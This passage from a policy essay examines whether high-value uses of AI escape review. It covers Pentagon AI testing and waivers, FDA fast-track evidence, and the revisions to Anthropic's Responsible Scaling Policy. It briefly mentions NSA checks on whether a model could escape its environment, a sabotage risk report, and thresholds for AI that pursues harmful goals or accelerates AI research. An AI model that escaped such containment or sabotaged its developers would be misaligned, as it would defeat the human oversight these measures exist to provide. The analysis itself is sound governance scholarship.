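The Pentagon has a good argument that it should decide how it uses AI, since voters can't remove the head of an AI company and a commander needs to know that a system will work tomorrow. But it could have bought its AI from someone else without declaring Anthropic a security risk. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or face the same label. If suppliers give up their limits, any limit has to come from the law and the Pentagon's own reviewers, who are short of staff.

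The dispute also increased the number of systems to review. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in evaluators, lawyers or testing facilities.

### Does delay cost lives?

The Pentagon's best argument for speed is that soldiers can die while they wait for better equipment. Hegseth's strategy is less blunt, but he said in a speech that the Pentagon would now treat barriers to testing and authorisation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Trump argued in NSPM-11 that AI can protect troops and help them carry out precise attacks that harm fewer civilians.

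The argument has some historical support. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for 1,169 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make buying such vehicles a top priority until 2007, and bombs killed many soldiers in the meantime.

Delaying an AI system can lose lives, but so can skipping its tests, so whether to wait depends on which would cause more deaths. Suppose a system that warns of drone attacks would save two soldiers a week, and testing it takes eight weeks. Waiting would then mean 16 more deaths. If the tests have a 10% chance of catching a fault that would kill 300 people, they save 30 lives on average, and the Pentagon should wait. If the chance is only 5%, they save 15, and it should deploy the system at once.

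The calculation counts every life equally, but officials might not. The soldiers who die during a delay are their own, while a targeting error may kill civilians in another country, who can't vote or easily sue. Officials who gave those civilian deaths half the weight would count only 15 lives saved by the better test, and would skip it. They would be ignoring part of the harm they cause, as a firm can when its assets are too small to cover the damage.

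The argument is also strongest in a war. In peacetime, a month's delay to a targeting system may lead to no deaths, apart from any effect on a future conflict. Yet Hegseth told the whole department to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and his seven leading projects include tools for office work. He would reply that the department is in a race with its rivals and can't catch up once a war has begun. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that being first matters so much. They think the advantage goes to the military that uses a technology most widely, and that troops will avoid a system they don't trust. If they are right, some testing speeds up adoption. GAO gives much the same reason for the Responsible AI programme.

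### Months of checks for a military chatbot

Even under the new strategy, the Pentagon took more than six months to introduce a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI and the department began work on it in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it in early July. It went live on 31 August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

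For these checks, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds a closed environment for each model, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A former official who had worked on such tests called the process "arduous". Elon Musk's Grok, which the Pentagon had agreed to add the previous December, took even longer and arrived on the same day.

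This is a counterexample to the claim that valuable systems skip review. GenAI.mil, the platform that hosts the chatbots, already had more than 1.7 million users and was one of Hegseth's seven leading projects. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine people at an Army corps had used it to write a full set of exercise orders in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The Pentagon also accepted a delay that went against the spirit of its 30-day target. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that ChatGPT Mil launched on an older model than OpenAI's latest.

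But the checks that Nextgov described were about security. They protect the Pentagon itself from leaks and intruders, and an owner has good reason to wait for a test that protects it. They don't measure how often the chatbot gives a wrong answer, or the harm a wrong answer might do to somebody outside the department.

The chatbot also does fairly harmless work, helping with planning, logistics and paperwork, and both OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they didn't want to use models on the platform for combat. The department develops and tests its combat AI separately, on classified networks, and the public can't see how long that takes. If those tests are longer and broader than the chatbot's, review increases with the stakes, as it should, but if they are shorter, the Pentagon would clearly fit the inversion claim. The quick addition of seven suppliers to the classified networks in May doesn't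 show which is true, because some of them may have spent months or years preparing.

### Waivers that expire

Some emergencies justify skipping a safeguard, so banning waivers would be a mistake. The aim should be to stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent. If a waiver has an end date, the system's owner has to justify renewing it, rather than someone else having to challenge the owner to restore the safeguard.

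Trump has already limited one kind of exception. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency that still needs such a company can make an exception for up to a year, and the agency's head must personally report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The Barrier Removal Board could follow the same rules when it waives a test, since it would be odd to limit keeping a disfavoured supplier more strictly than fielding an untested system.

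The EU's AI Act sets tighter rules for civilian emergencies. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, a national authority will be able to let someone use such a system before the usual assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission will last for a limited period while the assessment continues. In the most urgent cases, police will be able to use a system before requesting permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results.

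An expiry date can put pressure on reviewers. JPMorgan's higher risk limit was temporary too, and the bank's reviewers approved a faulty model the day before the limit expired. To prevent this, renewal should depend on evidence collected during the waiver, such as error rates and complaints, and somebody who doesn't gain from the system should judge that evidence. A second renewal could require a more senior official's signature. M-25-21 requires chief AI officers to recertify their waivers every year but doesn't limit how many times they can do so.

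Waivers for military systems are harder to publicize, since an enemy might learn from a detailed one which weapon has a weakness. The Pentagon could still publish how many waivers it has granted, how many have expired and which kinds of test they covered, and give the details to congressional committees in secret. The same rules should apply to findings that a use isn't high-impact and to long pilots. If waivers alone expired, agencies would have one more reason to rely on those findings or pilots instead.

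### Approval by Congress

For the gravest uses, Congress could go further and forbid deployment until it has voted to allow it. The list would have to be short, and the obvious candidates would be weapons that choose and attack people without human approval of each target, and AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These are close to the two uses Anthropic tried to prohibit by contract. A vote in Congress would answer the Pentagon's objection that a private company shouldn't make such decisions, because elected representatives would make them instead.

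A law would also be harder to escape than a department's own rule. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that aren't in statute, and presidents can't cancel a law by memorandum. Biden's national security rules on AI weren't in statute, and Trump withdrew them less than two years after Biden issued them. In a 2024 defence law, Congress made it US policy that AI shouldn't undermine human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and NSPM-11 left that law in place.

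It matters a great deal whether Congress must vote to allow something or vote to stop it. For large arms sales, the president notifies Congress, and the sale goes ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to stop it. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents normally need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019, it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed all three and the sales went ahead. Under a similar procedure for AI, Congress would probably receive many notices and block nothing. If the law instead banned a use until Congress approved it, the use would stay banned if Congress did nothing.

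The main argument against requiring Congress to approve military uses of AI is that it often takes months to pass urgent bills, and an enemy wouldn't wait. Few members could judge the reliability of a targeting model, either. Congress could reduce these problems by voting on types of use, with conditions, and leaving individual models and missions to the Pentagon. It could also allow emergency use for, say, 60 days, after which the Pentagon would have to stop unless Congress had agreed. Members might still approve too readily, because defence contractors employ people in their districts and nobody wants to be blamed for a soldier's death. Votes on types of use would at least be public and happen before anyone knew which contractor stood to gain.

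Congress would then depend on the Pentagon to check that each system met its conditions, and may have to order those checks directly. GAO noted that some of its earlier recommendations to the Pentagon on AI were still open in May 2026, and suggested that Congress consider requiring the Pentagon to carry them out. A law that allowed a type of weapon only while the Responsible AI office was fully staffed would give the Pentagon's leaders a reason to fill the seven empty posts.

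## Do higher stakes usually bring more oversight?

A drug company can lose millions of dollars in sales for every week regulators spend reviewing a new medicine, but it can't start selling the medicine until they approve it. A planemaker with a new airliner and a utility with a new nuclear reactor also have to wait for approval. These products are valuable and dangerous, and governments review them more strictly than almost anything else. If value usually led to lighter review, we would expect these products to be reviewed lightly.

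### Review that grows with the risk

In US aviation and medicine, valuable uses get more review than minor ones. A one-seat ultralight aircraft needs no airworthiness certificate, while a new type of airliner typically spends five to nine years in certification. The FDA lets companies sell vitamins without approving them first, but it expects trials in patients before it approves a new medicine.

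Rules for AI follow the same pattern on paper. The EU's AI Act imposes almost no requirements on spam filters and many more on software that screens job applicants, although most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The labs' own safety frameworks also require stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous abilities grow, which is partly why OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in 2026.

Companies may also restrain themselves without a regulator. Lyons (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In April 2026, after its own tests showed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy, Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave access to a small group of companies to help them improve their defences. Lyons argues that developers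 know their models best and have reputations to protect, and that lawsuits will both punish those who cause harm and reveal which designs are dangerous.

Lyons also thinks drug-style approval would suit AI badly. A drug's chemistry is fixed, while a language model can receive almost endless inputs, so a government certificate might give false reassurance. But this argument also weakens the case for self-policing, since a developer's own testers face the same range of inputs. Lawsuits come after the harm, and they do little if the victims can't trace it to its source or the company can't pay. Mythos shows that a company may hold back a valuable model when its own tests reveal an obvious danger. It is much weaker evidence that a company would do so when the danger is doubtful or the tests miss it.

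### How disasters led to strict review

In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety. The next year, Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law still favoured the companies, because a drug could go on sale after 60 days if the FDA didn't object.

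In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept rejecting the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the company withdrew its application. In 1962, Congress required proof that new drugs worked and ended automatic approval. The FDA had approved most new medicines within a few months in the 1950s, but reviews slowed as it added checks after thalidomide and other failures, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008).

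Oversight of aviation and nuclear power grew after major accidents. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board, and Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration two years later. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened the public and led to much stricter rules. Utilities also set up their own inspection body that year, because an accident at one plant could threaten the future of all the others.

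In most of these cases, people could see who had been hurt and what had hurt them. Organised professions also helped. Pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers, and their unions have long campaigned for safety rules. The American Medical Association began judging medicines in 1905, decades before the law required proof of safety. Such groups understand the product, and Stigler expected organised opponents like them to limit an industry's influence.

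Strict review is rarer where the victims are hard to identify. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, but nobody can tell which heart attacks a particular power station caused. Governments have never licensed coal plants nearly as strictly as reactors. So how strictly governments review a technology seems to depend more on how visible the harm is than on how large it is.

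Medicines, airliners and reactors are also a biased sample, because they are famous for strict review. Choosing them is the mistake Geddes described, in reverse. Financial derivatives were valuable and dangerous too, but in 2000 Congress exempted most privately negotiated ones from oversight by the main market regulators. Eight years later, some of them helped to bring down the insurer AIG, and the government had to rescue it.

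### Fast lanes for valuable drugs

Medicines are a better test than a list of industries because researchers can compare how the FDA reviewed each drug with the drug's later safety record. The FDA has four main programmes for speeding up promising drugs, which work in different ways.

| Programme | Started | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast track | 1987 | The company gets more help from the FDA while it develops the drug |
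| Priority review | 1992 | The FDA aims to decide in six months instead of ten |
| Accelerated approval | 1992 | The FDA accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must confirm the benefit later |
| Breakthrough therapy | 2012 | The company gets still closer help with development |

Under priority review, FDA reviewers examine the same kind of evidence in less time, while accelerated approval lets the agency decide with less evidence. Many drugs get both, and *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA's faster pathways often allow approval after fewer and shorter trials.

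Priority review is meant for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments, so it depends on value to patients, not expected sales. The FDA seems to select these drugs fairly well. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research that measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years. The median gain was 0.175 for treatments with priority review, equivalent to about 64 days in full health, and 0.007 for those with standard review, equivalent to less than three days.

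Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, followed all 338 new drugs the FDA approved between 2007 and 2017. By April 2021, 93% had had a safety event, usually a label change, and 24% had had a serious one, such as a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest) or withdrawal from the market.

Drugs that received only priority review had their first safety event at a rate 40% lower than drugs with no special treatment. Their rate of serious events was 37% higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Drugs that went through three or more programmes had about four times the rate of serious events, but that group had only 44 drugs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times.

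*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers 222 drugs from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 2.2 times as frequent after accelerated approval, but less than half as frequent among drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. The quickest reviews may have gone to drugs with unusually clear evidence, so speed itself probably didn't make them safer. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast reviews are always careless.

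Approving drugs on thin evidence looks like a bigger problem than approving them quickly. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that cancer treatments the FDA approved without randomised trials were more likely to need label changes for common side effects. But some research has also found more label changes after priority review, which is faster than standard review. And Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval, But Not Other Expedited Programs* reports on a study in which drugs tested on fewer people before approval generally had no more safety problems afterwards.

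These comparisons have two weaknesses. Drugs given faster reviews are often new kinds of treatment for very sick people, so they might cause more safety problems however long the FDA spent reviewing them. Researchers can also count only the problems that somebody found, and some drugs get more scrutiny after approval than others. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs. The FDA later took safety action on 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but on only 24 of the other 39. Two of the 52 left the market for safety reasons.

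### Approvals just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The fees bought the industry a faster review, but its drugs still had to go through one. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

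*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, New England Journal of Medicine, 2008) reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA couldn't reproduce these numbers and pointed out errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the agency's own records were missing many too. The corrected figures were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction narrowed the difference from almost fivefold to threefold.

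FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline would be normal and not a sign of a rush. But only 28% of the drugs in the corrected study were in the near-deadline group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

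*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, an application still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines.

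They then compared 337 drugs by when the FDA approved them. Approval in the last two months before a deadline was associated with 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are so rare. Based on the paper's standard error, it could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 32. Downing and colleagues, whose sample overlaps with this one, found 1.9 times as many safety events after near-deadline approvals.

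The difficulty of some drugs can't easily explain the whole difference. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might reach the deadline more often and also cause more problems later. But the comparison group included drugs that had missed their deadlines, and those were presumably difficult too. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rush the last stage, when they consult outside experts and settle the warnings on the label. FDA staff complained about this in a 2003 survey.

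The deadlines had about the same effect on safety for priority drugs as for standard ones, even though the priority drugs were more valuable and reviewers had less time for them. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got most drugs sooner.

### When is speed worth the risk?

Suppose two new medicines each have a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 600 people before anyone noticed. One medicine would save 50 lives a month and the other would save 2. That is about the same ratio as the median benefits of priority and standard drugs. A full review takes ten months and catches the fault 80% of the time, while a thinner review takes two months and catches it 50% of the time. Assume the maker can immediately correct any fault the reviewers find. The table shows the expected deaths from delay and from faults that the review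 misses.

| Review | Drug that saves 50 lives a month | Drug that saves 2 lives a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full, in ten months | 500 + 12 = 512 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| Thinner, in two months | 100 + 30 = 130 | 4 + 30 = 34 |
| Full, in two months with more reviewers | 100 + 12 = 112 | 4 + 12 = 16 |

Although the two drugs are equally dangerous, the first should get the thinner review and the second the full one if no more reviewers are available. So a valuable system can get less review than a minor one and still get enough. This reasoning applies only to a system's value to the people it helps. If the first drug saved no more lives than the second but earned 25 times as much, delaying it would lose its maker more money but do the public no more harm than delaying the second.

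The best option for both drugs is a full review in two months. If there are only enough reviewers to do this for one, the first drug should get the extra staff, because they would prevent 400 deaths there and only 16 with the second. Priority review is based on the same reasoning.

To justify a thinner review, someone has to know how many lives the system would save, how likely a serious fault is, how much damage it could do, and how much a longer review would improve the chance of finding it. Changing one of these estimates can change which review is better. If the hidden fault could kill 20,000 people, the thinner review would lead to 600 more deaths from missed faults and prevent only 400 through speed. If the first drug's maker had exaggerated and the drug saved only two lives a month, the full review would be slightly better.

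Drug companies have to measure a drug's benefit in trials before the FDA starts its review. AI developers often don't, and Epic's sepsis model performed much worse in Michigan than the company had reported. The case for speed is therefore strongest for a tool such as a tumour detector that has done well in an independent trial, and that hospitals can check against later diagnoses and switch off. It is weakest for a general-purpose model, because nobody can say how much harm its worst fault might do.

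### The FDA's priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Vouchers and promised a decision in one or two months on drugs that received one. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, puts the usual time at six to ten months. A drug could qualify because it met a large medical need, but also because its maker would produce it in America or sell it cheaply.

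This made political value a factor in which companies got vouchers. When the White House announced that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk would cut the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies in time for the president's news conference, according to the Associated Press (2026). A company could apply with a statement of just 350 words, and some got vouchers without asking.

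Officially, the vouchers made reviews faster without making them less thorough. Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma* quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying it was "the same people, same decisions" and that the agency could take longer if it needed to. Reviewers gave the Associated Press a different account. The FDA normally spends 60 days checking that an application is complete. Lilly wanted this done in one week for its obesity pill, and they agreed on two weeks. Some data on the pill's chemistry seemed to be missing, but a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A committee of senior leaders, not staff reviewers, voted on approvals. Two top officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme was legal.

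Reviewers could still delay decisions. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had done so for two voucher drugs because of concerns about safety and effectiveness. One was a Sanofi diabetes drug, which was delayed after a patient who had taken it died. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the willingness to wait "a very good sign".

Faster review probably saved lives in some cases. One voucher went to a combination of two Johnson & Johnson drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, which had cut the risk of death by 54% in a large trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The trial is good evidence of a large benefit, which the worked example requires. A low price or an American factory may be worth having, but neither helps a reviewer judge how long it is safe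 to spend on the data.

By November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers, none of them since Makary left in May, and had approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual. Reuters then reported that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again in charge of the timetables, though the Department of Health and Human Services says the programme is continuing (McGovern, 2026, in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

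It is too early to know whether the voucher drugs are less safe. Among the drugs in Zhu and Liu's study that had a serious safety event, the median time to the first was 2.3 years. At the rate they found, about three of the 12 voucher drugs would eventually have such an event without any added risk, so even a doubling of the risk would be hard to detect.

### Which version of the claim survives?

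The most valuable uses don't generally get less oversight, though they can when an exemption takes a whole class of them out of review, as with derivatives. But companies with a lot to gain press for faster or lighter review even in drug regulation, one of the strictest regimes. Drug companies pushed for review deadlines and then for vouchers, and Lilly tried to shorten a check that had been standard for more than 30 years.

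The evidence supports only a narrower version of the shortfall claim. Valuable drugs get less review time, but the studies don't show that this alone makes them less safe. Thin evidence and decisions made just before a deadline are clearer warning signs, though such last-minute decisions affect ordinary drugs as well.

In the strict regimes, the law forbids using a product until a regulator approves it, so an owner in a hurry has to persuade that regulator. Review can still fail, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. But an exception with little basis in law is fragile. Dan Troy, once the FDA's top lawyer, warned in January that a new administration could wipe out the vouchers "in a moment", and they seem to have stalled even before that.

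Some AI deployments meet these conditions. AI used in a hospital affects identifiable patients, doctors don't want to rely on a bad tool, and a regulator can already require approval for much medical software. Review of this AI could become strict without a disaster. A model that a lab uses only for its own research has no patients, no outside profession monitors it, and its failures may never become public. Strict review of that kind of AI would probably require either a visible accident or a legislature willing to act before one.

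## Do promises made in advance hold when they become expensive?

Where no law requires review, a company can still promise, before it has built a dangerous model, to delay any such model until certain safeguards are ready. The promise is easy to make then because there is nothing to delay. Its value depends on whether the company keeps it years later, when doing so might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

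### Why a good plan becomes tempting to drop

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain, and could announce that it will never build dams there. But people expect that once there are enough houses, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood, so they move in and it builds the dams. The government's aims haven't changed, and it has learned nothing new. Refusing to build was the best policy to announce, but no longer the best one to carry out once people lived there. Economists call this time-inconsistency.

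In an invented example, an AI company promises to pause if one of its models crosses a danger threshold. The promise helps it hire researchers and win cautious customers, which is worth $300m. The company sees a 20% chance of having to pause, which would cost $1bn, so the promise costs $200m on average and is worth making. Three years later, a model crosses the threshold. The company already has the $300m, and pausing would now cost the full $1bn. If breaking the promise would cost only $400m in lost trust, the company will break it. If the model were worth a tenth as much, pausing would cost $100m and the company would keep its promise.

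So if the penalty for breaking a promise is fixed, a company may keep the promise for minor models but break it for valuable ones. If staff and customers expect this, the promise won't earn the company $300m.

Another economist, Thomas Schelling, had already studied how people make promises believable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can promise silence, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling proposed that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could retaliate if the victim talked.

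A safety promise is more likely to hold if its trigger is clear enough for the company and its critics to agree when a model has met it. Outsiders need some way to check. The company has to lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, so the penalty has to grow with the value of the model. It also helps if rivals have made the same promise, because a company loses less by waiting if they can't overtake it. Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other should divide a large promise into small steps, so that neither risks much before seeing what the other does.

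### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, planning to fill them in later.

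Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and eleven had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Such promises can also help with hiring. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. This gives rivals a reason to match the practice, and Anthropic risks losing recruits if it abandons it.

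The promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how the clause changed. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, even if that developer was neither malicious nor close to causing a disaster.

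The first big test came in May 2025. Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for helping with weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

About a week before activating its ASL-3 protections, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal one. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but given the timing, outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic had thought harder about the threat or had run out of time to meet the old standard.

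### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards but turned several stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry that it wouldn't necessarily follow alone. In exchange, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some internal ones, and a public list of safety goals.

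In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

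The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, governments would require similar safeguards from everyone, but the US government had turned towards competition and growth. The third was that companies could not build some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

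All three stemmed from the problem of rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. The policy adds that this "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it.

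Some of this is learning, not time-inconsistency, because nobody knew in 2023 how vague the tests would be. But when Anthropic wrote the first policy, it expected that some later safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would have stepped in by then. It made a promise it suspected it couldn't keep without help, partly because announcing it would influence others. This fits Kydland and Prescott's description of time-inconsistency quite well.

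Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a convincing public warning, whereas few people will notice a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then defends the release. They point out that many people had believed the promise was binding, despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic hadn't corrected them. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

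They came to support the change partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or used the escape clause and argued that its own contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it wouldn't pause on its own. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it means accepting that the original promise would probably have failed when it mattered.

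### Why a costly threshold may go undeclared

Williams and Freund also report a less obvious argument for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to decide for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and concluding that it had could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to conclude this, which could mislead everyone about the danger.

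Suppose the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a model has crossed the line. If declaring this means a month of extra record-keeping, managers can declare it as a precaution. If it means a year's pause, they have a good reason to ask for another study first, and they can do so without lying. The stricter the consequence, the more evidence the company will want before it accepts that the rule applies. JPMorgan's traders had a similar reason to prefer the risk model that put them back under their limit.

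A decision in early 2026 shows how this could happen, though not that it did. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of one of the company's entry-level researchers. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to argue in detail that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. According to its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which provided part of the argument the old threshold would have required.

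### What the later versions changed

Anthropic's own record of changes lists nine versions up to July 2026, which was still the latest in early November.

| Version | Main changes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Sets if-then thresholds and promises a pause | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests models every six months instead of three, widens the escape clause, adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mostly looser |
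| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons, but drops a promise to define each level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause, adds risk reports and public goals | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Later trigger, on one reading |
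| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review | Stricter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold, lets fewer staff see fully unredacted reports, requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Several of Anthropic's changes made its policy stricter, so giving in to temptation can't explain every change. But none of the stricter changes required the company to delay a model.

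Some changes also followed small failures to comply. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. The lapse was trivial and the explanation sensible, but in Rasmussen's model, standards drift through adjustments that are each easy to defend.

A lot can depend on how the research threshold is defined. Version 3.0 set it at AI that could fit two years of progress into one. That could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall pace at which AI improves. Anthropic said in April that it had meant the second, which is much harder to reach.

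Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much harder it is to double the overall pace of AI progress than to double researchers' productivity. Overall progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, improving methods k times as fast takes k² times as much work from researchers. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. A threshold based on doubling their productivity would have come much sooner.

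The July version narrowed the threshold again. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI research tools kept it steady. The tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold wouldn't apply. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect AI progress that speeds itself up, and steady progress is weak evidence of that.

### Anthropic says it has crossed the line

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the evaluation group METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers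 at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the review, argued the next day that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

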